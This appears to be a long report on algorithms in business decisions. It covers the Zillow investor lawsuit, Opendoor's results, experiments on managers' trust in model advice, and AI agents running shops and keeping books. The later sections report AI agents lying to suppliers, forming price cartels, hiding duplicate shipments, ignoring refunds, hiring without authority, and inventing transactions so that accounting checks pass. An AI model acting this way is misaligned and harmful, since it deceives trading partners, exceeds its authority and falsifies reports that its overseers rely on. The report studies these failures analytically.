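The investors sued over what Zillow had told them about its home purchases, since overpaying for houses is not fraud. In August 2021 the company attributed its record purchases partly to "the progress we have made in strengthening our pricing models". Parker also credited a new version of the Zestimate that used a neural network. The investors argued that the real cause of the record purchases was the overlays, which Zillow had not disclosed.

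Zillow's class A shares fell by about 38% between 29 October and 3 November 2021, as news of the losses and the closure came out. In a court filing quoted in KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*, Zillow's lawyers said the company had disclosed all the risks of a new business that "simply did not work out".

The case turned on these statements for five years:

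- In December 2022 Judge Thomas Zilly let most of the claims proceed, in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022). He dismissed one allegation because it concerned a forward-looking statement, as A&O Shearman's *Western District Of Washington Largely Declines To Dismiss Putative Class Action* (2022) explains.
- In August 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2024) allowed the case to continue on behalf of everyone who had bought Zillow shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021 and lost money as a result.
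- The Ninth Circuit (2025) upheld that decision in September 2025. It found that the November announcements revealed new information about the pricing problems, and suggested that Zillow's earlier statements may have obscured them.
- Zillow (2026) asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling, arguing that the bad news did not correspond closely enough to the earlier statements. The court declined to hear the case on 5 October 2026.

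Just over three weeks later, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the investors' lawsuit, subject to court approval (Bishop, 2026). It admitted no wrongdoing. The investors' law firm, Hagens Berman (2026), said the settlement may be the largest in a securities case in that court's history.

Stempel reports in *Zillow va verser 212,5 millions de dollars pour régler un recours collectif* that insurance will cover about $48 million of the $212.5 million settlement. The other $164.5 million reduces the company's value, so the loss falls on its current shareholders, most of whom had no part in setting the offers. The case did not test whether Zillow's directors had met their own legal duties.

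Zillow might have defended the overlays as a business risk if it had disclosed them. Once a firm adjusts a model's output by hand, it should not report the results as the model's.

### Opendoor's results since 2025

Opendoor, Zillow's main competitor, stayed in the business. In *Q3 2025 Open House* (2025), its new chief executive, Kaz Nejatian, said he was "refounding" it as a software and AI company that would make money through better pricing and faster resale. The next two quarterly reports, *Q4 2025 Open House* (2026) and *Q1 2026 Open House* (2026), show higher margins and fewer houses that had been on the market for months.

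| Quarter | Homes bought | Gross margin | Net loss | Homes on the market for over 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1,169 | 7.2% | $90 million | 51% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,706 | 7.7% | $1,096 million | 33% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2,474 | 10.0% | $173 million | 10% |

Gross margin leaves out the cost of holding and selling the houses. Opendoor's contribution margin, which includes those costs, was 2.2% in the third quarter of 2025, so it had about as little room for error as Zillow. Opendoor made a gross profit of $57 million in the fourth quarter, so its loss of more than $1 billion that quarter did not come mainly from bad purchases.

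Nejatian credits more accurate pricing for part of the improvement. But Opendoor bought 8,241 homes in 2025, down from 14,684 in 2024, and a company that makes lower offers will also buy fewer houses and earn more on each. Zillow earned its high returns in early 2021 this way, while its forecasts were wrong.

Opendoor's purchases have since risen by 77% in the second quarter of 2026, to roughly 4,400, and the share of homes on the market for over 120 days fell to 9%, according to its *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026). The company said that at the end of 2026 it would be on course for a profit, by its own adjusted measure, over the following 12 months. It has also expanded a product called "Cash Now, More Later", which ties up much less of its money in each house and so makes a bad forecast less costly. The houses Opendoor bought as it sped up its purchases are a harder test of its pricing, and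 their margins are better evidence than how many it bought or how quickly the first of them sold.

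## Experiments on managers' trust in a model's advice

Zara's records could not establish algorithm aversion. Experimenters test for it by giving two groups identical advice, telling one group that it comes from a person and the other that it comes from an algorithm, and comparing the groups' decisions.

### Machines, new employees and research projects

CIMA sponsored Gubini and Marsula's study of the demand for a model's advice on a firm's internal investments. FM magazine's *Mitigating algorithm aversion for internal investment decisions* describes the experiment. Each participant played a manager who had five minutes to choose one of three machines or one of three job candidates, using five criteria such as yearly cost, expected years of service and flexibility. Before deciding, participants could pay for a recommendation from an algorithm. They earned more for a better final choice.

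About 50% of the people buying a machine paid for the model's advice, compared with about 20% of those hiring. The criteria were comparable, so the difference probably reflects what people think algorithms are good at. Gubini and Marsula suggest that hiring involves more emotion, and that employees consider algorithms less fair and trustworthy when a task calls for subjective judgement.

Explaining the algorithm's general benefits raised demand for its advice among participants making a hiring decision, nearly to the level among those buying a machine. The explanation had little effect on the machine buyers. A more technical explanation worked less well. According to AICPA & CIMA's *Algorithm Aversion in Internal Investment Decision-Making* (2025), the advantage of the general explanation was clearest for tasks such as hiring. But the general explanation also included a statement that the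 fictional firm's management favoured asking for the advice, and some participants may simply have been following that preference.

People can also decline to pay for advice without distrusting it. Suppose a participant earns €10 for the right choice and has an 80% chance of making it alone. If the advice would raise that chance to 85%, it is worth €0.50, and anyone charged €1 should refuse. Gubini and Marsula offered no human adviser for comparison, so they measured demand for an algorithm's advice, which is not quite the same as algorithm aversion. Almost 80% of those who paid took the advice into account in some way. This means that when the advice was offered without an explanation, roughly 40% of all the machine buyers and 16% of all the recruiters used it. The researchers do not say in the article how they found their participants.

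In an earlier experiment, senior executives trusted advice from an AI system more than advice from a person. Keding and Meissner (2021), in *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, gave 150 of them a written scenario about an investment in research and development (R&D). The executives were more willing to act on the AI system's advice and thought the resulting decision was better, partly because they believed AI had made the process more structured.

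Keding and Meissner call this overreliance. The investment was imaginary, so nobody can know whether the executives who followed the AI would have lost money. The experiment is therefore better evidence that executives prefer AI advice than that they rely on it too much. Its results also conflict less with Gubini and Marsula's than they appear to from the headline figures. A research project is far harder to judge than three machines with five known characteristics, and people who are unsure of their own judgement have more reason to want advice.

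Averages can also hide wide disagreement. In a related study, Meissner and Keding told senior executives that an AI system had recommended investing in a new technology, then asked how likely they were to invest and how much. The answers varied so much that the study's announcement was titled *Same AI Advice Prompts Executives to Make Entirely Different Choices*.

### Measuring how far advice moves an estimate

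Many forecasting experiments measure reliance by the weight of advice. Participants make a first estimate, see the advice and then give a final estimate:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it fully. Suppose a manager expects to sell 115 lamps a week, sees a model's forecast of 135 and settles on 120. The weight is 5/20, or 0.25. If the same manager would have settled on 125 after getting the same forecast from a colleague with an equally good record, the weight for the colleague would be 0.5. The difference of 0.25 would measure the manager's algorithm aversion.

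How much weight the advice deserves depends on how accurate the manager and the model are. If their errors are unrelated and neither tends to forecast too high or too low, the final forecast is most accurate at this weight:

w = σ²(manager) / (σ²(manager) + σ²(model))

Each σ is the standard deviation of a forecaster's errors. If σ is 20 lamps for the manager and 10 for the model, the best weight on the model's advice is 400/500, or 0.8, so a manager who gives it 0.25 relies on it far too little. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, and a manager who gives the model 0.8 relies on it too much. A researcher who reports only that people gave an algorithm a weight of 0.6 has therefore not shown whether they trusted it too much or too little.

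Different behavior can also produce the same average weight. If one manager copies the model's 135 and another sticks to 115, their average weight is 0.5, the same as for two managers who choose 125. A firm that wants to catch copied errors needs to know which is happening.

### Giving up one's own forecast

Experiments usually have participants make their own forecast before offering them an algorithm's, which may exaggerate algorithm aversion. People are reluctant to abandon a forecast they have just worked out, and they know how they reached it but know little about the algorithm's. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, removed the algorithm's disadvantage by giving participants two finished forecasts at once.

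The 138 participants had an average of 27 years' work experience. About 35% worked in sales and distribution and 19% in management accounting. Each played a division's head of finance, who had to report expected sales growth to top management and earned more for an accurate figure. Participants saw two forecasts. The 4.2% forecast always came from a management accountant, while the 5.9% forecast came from either a second management accountant or an algorithm. Participants could also see how accurate both sources had been in the past.

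| Source of the 5.9% forecast | Its past record compared with the first accountant's | Average growth reported | Implied weight on the 5.9% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second accountant | Equally accurate | 4.70% | 0.29 |
| Algorithm | Equally accurate | 4.66% | 0.27 |
| Second accountant | More accurate | 4.88% | 0.40 |
| Algorithm | More accurate | 4.71% | 0.30 |

The weights in the last column are calculated from the averages. For example, 4.71% lies 30% of the way from 4.2% to 5.9%. Participants gave the algorithm's advice about as much weight as the second accountant's, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Each group had only about 35 people, though, so the experiment could have missed a moderate aversion to the algorithm.

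Participants made surprisingly little use of the past record. Where the second source had been more accurate, its past errors added up to 7.3 percentage points, against 16.7 for the first accountant. The formula for the best weight gives the second source's forecast a weight of about 0.84. Participants gave it less than half that weight, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. This error was larger than any difference between the weights they gave the person and the algorithm.

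Kotzian and colleagues think that people are slower to notice a good record when it belongs to an algorithm. They asked participants to compare the two sources' past performance on a seven-point scale. A better record raised the second source's rating by 0.46 points if it was a person and by 0.21 if it was an algorithm. The rise for a person was statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and the rise for an algorithm was not significant, so the explanation is plausible but not firmly established. In a second experiment, adding a description of how the 5.9% forecast was produced slightly increased participants' use of it, by a similar amount whether it came from a person or an algorithm.

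### Advisers who can take the blame

Managers also use advice to protect themselves. In *Managerial advice-taking* (2023), Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch asked 143 managers in German-speaking countries to forecast a year's sales of walking frames. All of them were responsible for a budget and supervised at least one employee. A recommended forecast came from either a human marketing expert or an AI system, and the number was the same either way.

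The researchers deliberately made the recommended forecast inaccurate. Sales were growing by about 5% a year, but the forecast combined 70% of the previous year's sales with 30% of the previous year's forecast, so it tended to lag behind actual sales. For example, if the previous forecast was 220,000 and actual sales were 240,000, the method would give 234,000, although 5% growth would take sales to 252,000. Managers who wanted to be accurate therefore had to change the recommendation.

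A manager whose forecast was wrong by more than 10% had to write the board a justification of at least 200 characters. Some managers, however, were exempt if they had left the adviser's recommendation unchanged, so they could blame the adviser for the error.

| Adviser | Could the adviser take the blame? | Average change to the recommendation | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | No | 5.05% | 16.98% |
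| Marketing expert | Yes | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI system | No | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI system | Yes | 5.99% | 16.97% |

Managers treated the expert and the AI alike when the adviser could not take the blame. When the expert could be blamed, they corrected the bad forecast only about half as much, and their own forecasts became slightly worse. They did not use the AI to avoid blame in the same way, although they rated it as no less competent or trustworthy than the expert. Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers expect a superior to accept "the expert got it wrong" more readily than "the AI got it wrong". Managers who felt comfortable interacting with the AI were more willing to use it as a scapegoat, changing its forecast by 4.48%, compared with 6.85% among managers who did not feel comfortable.

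The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The difference between the expert and the AI is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.059), and the effect on forecast errors is weaker still. The researchers also excluded everyone who answered a comprehension question wrongly, which left only 23 managers whose expert could take the blame, compared with 43 whose expert could not. The managers who answered correctly may also differ from those who were excluded.

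The managers also had little money at stake. They received €1.25 for taking part and could earn at most another €0.67 for accuracy, so some may just have wanted to avoid writing the justification. Aschauer and colleagues reply that such managers would have left the AI's forecast alone too, whereas the managers in the study changed it.

The experiment suggests a risk for firms that require a written reason only when someone overrides a model. Those reasons help a firm learn which overrides are worthwhile. But Aschauer and colleagues cite earlier research by Fildes and Goodwin, who found that forecasters made fewer and smaller changes when they had to explain them in writing. If accepting a forecast requires no explanation, accepting becomes the safe choice even for a manager who can see that the forecast is bad. A firm could reduce that temptation by also asking managers to explain a random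 sample of their acceptances.

### Figures that an outsider will examine

Having to justify a figure can make people rely more on an algorithm. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, distinguish operating decisions, such as whether to sell an asset, from reporting decisions, such as what value to disclose for it. They had 410 online workers estimate the value of a house. Some were deciding whether to sell it, and the others were stating its value on an application for a business loan.

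After making a first estimate, each participant received advice from an estate agent called Val Jones or an online valuation tool called eValEstate. The advice was always 6% below the participant's first estimate, because people tend to give less weight to advice further from their own opinion. The advice therefore contained no information about the house, so a high weight of advice in this experiment does not indicate good judgement. Some participants also learned that 90% of the adviser's valuations were within $5,000 of the sale price.

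| Decision and adviser | Weight of advice without the accuracy figure | Weight of advice with the accuracy figure |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to sell, algorithm | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Loan application, algorithm | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Loan application, estate agent | 0.58 | 0.79 |

For people deciding whether to sell, the accuracy figure increased reliance on the estate agent and the algorithm by similar amounts. On the loan application, it increased reliance only on the estate agent. Aghazadeh and colleagues argue that people who expect scrutiny examine the evidence more critically, and that "90% accurate" then reminds them that the algorithm makes mistakes. People also already gave the algorithm a lot of weight, which left less room for an increase.

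The high starting weight may matter more to a finance department than the accuracy figure's effect. Without that figure, people who had to present a number to a lender preferred the algorithm, apparently because it seemed objective. In a follow-up experiment, participants aiming to be objective favoured the algorithm more than those aiming to be accurate.

These online workers and the managers forecasting walking frames wanted different kinds of protection. An algorithm's number can look unbiased to a loan officer, but it doesn't much help a manager who needs somebody to blame when the number is wrong. Most management accounting supports operating decisions, so publishing a model's accuracy should usually increase its use. But a controller whose forecast will go to a bank may want to attribute it to an algorithm even if a better forecast is available.

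Greater accountability does not always change how much people trust AI. In *Managers' Trust in AI Expert Recommendations*, an undergraduate honours thesis at East Carolina University, Carlson (2025) asked senior accounting students to act as CFOs. Students who received a recommendation from a human expert trusted it more than those who received one from an AI expert. Half of each group also faced a higher level of accountability, which made no significant difference to their trust in either source. A small effect is still possible, and the students, unlike real CFOs, did not have their jobs at stake.

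### Pay, explanations and accuracy scores

Paying people for results can increase their use of a model. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) had almost 1,500 people estimate prices under different pay contracts. Participants relied more on an algorithm's advice when their pay depended on their own performance or their rank in a tournament than when it was fixed. Greiner and colleagues contrast this with experiments from 1986 and 1990, in which money seemed to encourage people to put unproductive effort into their own judgement instead of using the algorithm.

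Zara's country managers also earned more when revenue rose, yet they often rejected the prices its system recommended. Participants in an experiment can see that their pay depends on the estimate they are making. A markdown on one category of tops is one of hundreds of decisions that affect a manager's bonus, so the incentive to get it right is much weaker.

Explaining how an algorithm works has less reliable effects. In *The effects of disclosing an algorithm's inner workings and analytic thinking*, Pinzger (2025) asked people to divide 100% between two sales forecasts, one from a product manager and one from a data scientist who used an algorithm.

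In the first experiment, with 196 online participants, those who had read about how the algorithm worked gave it 56.8% and the others gave it 55.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second, with 90 participants, people gave the algorithm 47.2% if they knew only that it existed, 59.9% after a short explanation and 58.5% after a longer one with examples and repetition. The longer explanation may have overloaded some readers, but the drop of 1.4 points is too small to show this. Further detail may have made no difference in the first experiment because Pinzger had told even the less informed participants slightly more about the algorithm than the least informed group in the second. Because a data scientist presented the algorithm's forecast throughout, some participants may have trusted the data scientist more than the algorithm.

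Many people do not want an explanation for advice. Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights* describes an experiment by Jenkin, Ovchinnikov, Ying and Kelley in which 363 business students played hosts on a short-term rental website. Each student set a price, received a recommendation from a human or an AI adviser to raise or lower it, and could ask for the reasons. Only half asked, and students asked AI advisers less often than human ones. Many of those who asked still kept their original price.

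Every recommendation would have increased the students' expected revenue, yet they were much less willing to cut a price than to raise it. Suppose a host charges $150 a night and has a 60% chance of finding a guest, for an expected revenue of $90. Charging $130 with a 75% chance would raise that to $97.50, but the lost $20 is easier to notice than the better odds. The students were somewhat more likely to accept a recommendation from AI than from a person, so they were mostly resisting the lower price rather than the model. Managers who override a model's price cuts may also be reacting to the lower price.

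A firm should not try to increase trust in a model beyond what its accuracy justifies. Ertel (2025), in *Three Essays on Effects of Predictive Analytics on Planning and Decision-Making*, reports a laboratory experiment on two kinds of figures that can accompany a sales forecast, one describing the technical skill behind the forecast and the other describing the stability of the underlying sales data. Figures about skill always made the forecast more credible, even when this was not warranted, while figures about stability helped people match their trust to the forecast's actual accuracy.

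A model that forecasts a shop's sales very accurately on average may still be little better than a guess for a toy whose sales double one month and halve the next. An overall score such as "90% accurate" doesn't show this, so a manager deciding how many of that toy to order needs to know how unpredictable its sales are.

### Advice from language models

In most of these experiments, participants saw only a short description of the algorithm and a number on a screen. A language model can also generate arguments for its forecast and answer questions about it, which may make both good and bad advice more persuasive.

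Dataconomy's *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025) describes an experiment in which executives forecast Nvidia's share price one month ahead. After the executives made a first forecast, the researchers randomly assigned them either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT alone. They all then forecast the price again. The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic, and their forecasts got worse.

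Luck largely determines who comes closest to predicting next month's share price, so the increase in optimism is more informative than the loss of accuracy. ChatGPT may not have been the only cause of either, because the executives in the discussion groups had colleagues who could object to an optimistic forecast, while the ChatGPT users worked alone. The experiment did not test what happens when managers consult a model first and then defend the result to their colleagues, as they could in a budget round.

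A 2025 experiment measured automation bias more directly. *AI-Augmented Executive Decision-Making* (Sneider, 2026) reports that Wharton School researchers studied 1,372 people over about 10,000 trials. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants followed it 80% of the time. Access to AI also made them more confident, even though half of its answers were deliberately wrong. The 80% figure may not apply to managers judging forecasts about products they know well. Unlike an ordinary participant, a merchant who has just spoken to a supplier has a reason to doubt a bad forecast.

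But people with such knowledge do not always combine it well with a model's advice. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites research showing that decision-makers with private information weigh AI advice naively. It also cites a 2025 study by DosSantos DiSorbo and co-authors, in which warnings and endorsements helped people adjust AI forecasts for unusual cases. A retailer's forecast, for example, might come with a note that the model's training data include no case of a competitor opening across the road.

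Employees can also consult their own chatbot about a company forecast. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) sets out a forecasting game to study this. Players act as city managers and receive advice from the organisation's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. In one part, they must enter a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's recommendation, so the researchers can separate people's willingness to seek advice from their willingness to follow it. Another part tests what happens if the organisation's AI adjusts its advice to offset the personal AI's influence. A vendor could be tempted to make this adjustment for much the same reason that the hotel adviser had for exaggerating its price changes.

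### What finance professionals say, and what people do

Financial Modeling Institute's *New survey from financial modeling leaders finds human judgment remains essential* (2026) reports the views of 63 experts from 26 countries who build financial models, the spreadsheets and programs that firms use to value investments and plan budgets. None of them said they would feel confident relying on an AI-generated model for a high-stakes decision without independent human review.

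Even so, 86% of them had used AI for financial modelling in the previous year, although 70% said it was involved in no more than a quarter of their work. Nearly half had saved little or no measurable time, and nearly half worked in organisations without a formal policy on AI in financial modelling. The institute sells accreditation to people who build financial models, and the 63 experts are members of a council it set up, so both have an interest in the conclusion that human expertise remains essential. Their unanimity is still striking, given how many of them use AI.

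Capgemini surveyed 500 top executives and published the results in January 2026. Sneider reports that more than half of top executives now use AI to support strategic decisions. Only 41% of the chief executives and CFOs had above-average trust in its output.

In several experiments, participants' stated trust in advice poorly predicted how they used it. Kotzian and colleagues found no link between how much participants trusted a forecast and how much they used it. The managers forecasting walking frames said they trusted the AI and the marketing expert about equally, but used them differently when blame was at stake. The online workers who valued a house rated the estate agent as slightly more credible overall than the algorithm (5.30 against 5.08 on a seven-point scale), but they gave the algorithm more weight on the loan application when no accuracy figure was given.

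People who demand human review may also rely heavily on AI. The modelling experts considered whether somebody should check a model, while the Wharton experiment showed that a person can look at a wrong answer and accept it. An expert may sincerely insist on review and then, at the end of a long day, approve an AI-generated budget that contains a mistake. To find out how often that happens, a firm has to plant errors and count how many its reviewers catch.

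### What students and online workers can show about managers

Experiments with students and online workers can reveal general habits, such as whether people give the same number more weight when a person's name is attached to it. Aghazadeh and colleagues chose house prices because ordinary people understand them, and so could study the effect of justification without recruiting managers and auditors, who are scarce. Their participants felt only slightly more pressure to justify themselves on the loan application than when deciding whether to sell (3.82 versus 3.44 on a seven-point scale). A CFO dealing with a bank may feel much more pressure.

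Logg, Minson and Moore found that experienced professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did. An experiment with online workers could therefore overstate how readily an experienced buyer or controller would follow a model's advice.

Yet the subject of the decision and who would answer for it seem to have mattered at least as much as the participants' jobs, since results varied among both students and people with management experience. The accounting students trusted AI less than a human expert, while the business students were slightly more willing to follow it. Among those with management experience, Keding and Meissner's executives preferred AI, the practitioners who compared two growth forecasts showed no clear preference, and Aschauer's managers avoided the AI only when they were looking for a scapegoat.

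Even the real managers in these experiments are role-playing. They have no suppliers to call and no history with the adviser. The median manager spent about 16 minutes on the walking-frame forecast, and the online workers spent about seven minutes on the house task. These sessions are too short to show reliance that develops over months. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes a loan officer who gets used to following accurate recommendations without much thought, and then struggles to judge an unusual application when the system offers no help.

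A firm can run a longer experiment on its own staff. Suppose its planning team checks and endorses all of a model's sales forecasts. For three months, half of the category managers could see the forecasts under the model's name and the other half under the team's. Both labels would be accurate. Each manager would enter an estimate before seeing the forecast and another afterwards. If managers gave more weight to the forecasts under the team's name, the firm would have evidence of algorithm aversion among the people who set its orders. It could also compare both estimates with actual sales to find out whether that aversion was costing it money.

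## AI agents that buy stock, set prices and keep accounts

In the experiments on trust, a person read the model's figure and then made the decision. An AI agent can act on its own figure by ordering goods, changing prices and recording sales. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this in 2025 by letting Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, describes what went wrong.

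### A language model as shopkeeper

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet where customers paid. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, set it up with Anthropic and put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge under the nickname Claudius. Claudius was instructed to make a profit and told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

The agent could search the web, email wholesalers, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It kept notes on its cash balance and projected cash flow because the shop's full history would have been more text than a language model can process at once. Anthropic let the agent choose the products, set the prices and decide when to reorder, while people watched the results. Andon Labs' employees stocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without the agent's knowledge, played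 the part of the wholesalers.

Many of the errors had nothing to do with forecasting. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, which sell for about $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes, a running joke among the staff, without checking what they cost, and sold some at a loss. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a refrigerator where employees could get it for free, even after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

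The agent also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, which was effectively a general price cut because they were nearly all of its customers. For example, a snack that cost the shop $2.40 and sold for $3 would contribute $0.60 at full price but lose $0.15 at the discount. When an employee questioned the discount, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Customers also persuaded it to give away other items, including a tungsten cube.

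The shop lost money, and its net value fell most steeply when the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost. For a time, the agent also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person. An agent that relies on its own notes could later treat details it invented as records of real orders or payments.

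Anthropic blamed a lack of suitable tools, and suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

### Better tools and a lenient chief executive

Anthropic's follow-up *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports much better results with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent now had software for tracking customers and orders, a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. It could not pay suppliers itself, so it had to check with a person before each purchase.

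One of the most useful changes was a simple procedure that required the agent to look up a new product's price and delivery time before quoting for it. Its quoted prices and delivery times increased but became more realistic. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to the newer models, because the tools and instructions changed during the same months. Anthropic notes that its staff, who were the customers, had also begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals.

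Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. It set sales targets, demanded a margin of at least 50% and required Claudius to ask permission for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A 20% discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2, whereas a full refund costs it $10. A report on discounts alone would therefore have made Cash look successful.

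Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money in spite of Cash, its AI chief executive. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same weaknesses, so a firm gets little protection from separating duties between agents that share a model.

Both agents also came close to breaking the law. An engineer asked whether the shop would agree now on a price for onions in January. Cash proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which one side would pay the other any difference from the market price. If onions had risen to $0.90, the shop would have owed $100 on a product it had no need to trade. Cash cancelled the plan after an employee told the agents that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. After reports of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour. Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage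 was below California's minimum.

### Businesses outside the office

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It made nearly all the choices about stock and design and hired two people, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). People signed the lease and helped with permits, and Andon Labs, as the legal employer, guaranteed the workers' pay.

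Luna did not schedule anyone for opening day and had to find an employee at the last minute. It also ordered too many kinds of scented candle. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, the shop had lost about $13,000 within weeks, and Luna calculated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even.

That target is useful only if everyone knows what "earn" means. Rent is about $250 a day. If the goods cost half their selling price, daily sales of $500 would cover the goods and the rent but leave nothing for wages. To have $500 left after paying for the goods, the shop would need sales of $1,000 a day. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* put the shop's total revenue at $2,000 at one early point.

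Axel Backlund, one of Andon Labs' founders, said that Luna could do each task individually but that turning a profit might need "a strategic element". In September the shop was still losing money, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to a report by SFGate. The founders had not expected it to be lucrative, and they had committed it to $270,000 of rent before it sold anything. Without a human-managed shop on similar terms for comparison, it is impossible to say how much of the loss Luna caused. Andon Labs has nevertheless gone on to AI-run cafés, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026).

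In Andon Labs' newest trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents come up with the business as well as run it. At the start of December 2026, eight of the businesses listed there had made 11 sales between them and lost a total of $1,142. New businesses usually spend money before they earn any, so it is too early to conclude much from the losses. But the low number of sales suggests that finding customers is harder than serving an office full of colleagues.

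### What a simulated year of trading measures

Simulations make comparisons easier because every model gets the same task. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, restocks the machine and sets prices. Demand varies with the price, the season, the weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model goes more than ten days in a row without paying.

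A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the test shows whether a model can stick to a plan and track its business over a long period. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs. The February scores below come from Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, and the later ones from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

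| Model | Score reported | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | Just under $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Just over $8,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Summer 2026 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |

The best score nearly doubled in about seven months. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, though nobody has earned that much by playing through the year. The best score is still only a quarter of that estimate.

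Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, so a newer model does not always run the business better. The most profitable model may also not be the best one to use once fees are counted. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which cuts Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381. Astra's average has a margin of error of more than $1,000, so that lead is too small to show which model earns more after fees.

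A bank balance is also a poor measure of profit. A model that ignores a justified $20 refund ends the year with $20 more, although a real shop would still owe the money and might lose the customer. In a competitive version of the test, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In one run, Opus 5 wrote in its reasoning that ignoring refund emails saved money and carried no clear penalty. Models could report problems to a simulated management, but every report got the same automatic reply and led to no action.

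Several models also deceived their suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it deliberately made the number up. Opus 5.5 cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games, which would be price fixing between real firms. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

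A high score did not require deception, since GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance and, by this count, never lied. The instructions described the bank balance as all that mattered and set no rules for dealing with suppliers or customers. A firm that gives an agent a profit target would have to add such rules and check supplier correspondence as well as margins to know whether the agent followed them.

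### Closing the books every month

Grok 4.7's hidden shipments would also have falsified a real shop's accounts. If a supplier sends a second $60 case by mistake and the shop sells it without recording the debt, the margin report overstates profit by $60. An honest mistake in the books can do as much harm, because each month's accounts start from the previous month's balances.

In *AccountingBench* (2025), the accounting-software company Penrose gave language models a year of financial records from a real company, had them close the books each month, and compared the results with an accountant's. The best models stayed close to the accountant's figures in the early months but drifted as their errors built up. When the books did not match the bank records, some models used invented or unrelated transactions to make the check pass.

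The drift can begin with one wrong entry. A retailer buys 1,000 lamps in January at $37 each and pays $3,000 for delivery. The delivery charge is part of the cost of the lamps, so they cost $40 each, but an agent records the $3,000 as an office expense. The lamps sell for $70 each.

| | January | February | March | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps sold | 400 | 400 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correct profit | $12,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
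| Profit in the agent's books | $10,200 | $13,200 | $6,600 | $30,000 |

Bank reconciliation reveals no error, because all the payments are recorded and add up. By the end of March, the total profit is also right. But a manager comparing the months would think that something went wrong in January and that February went well, when the two months were identical.

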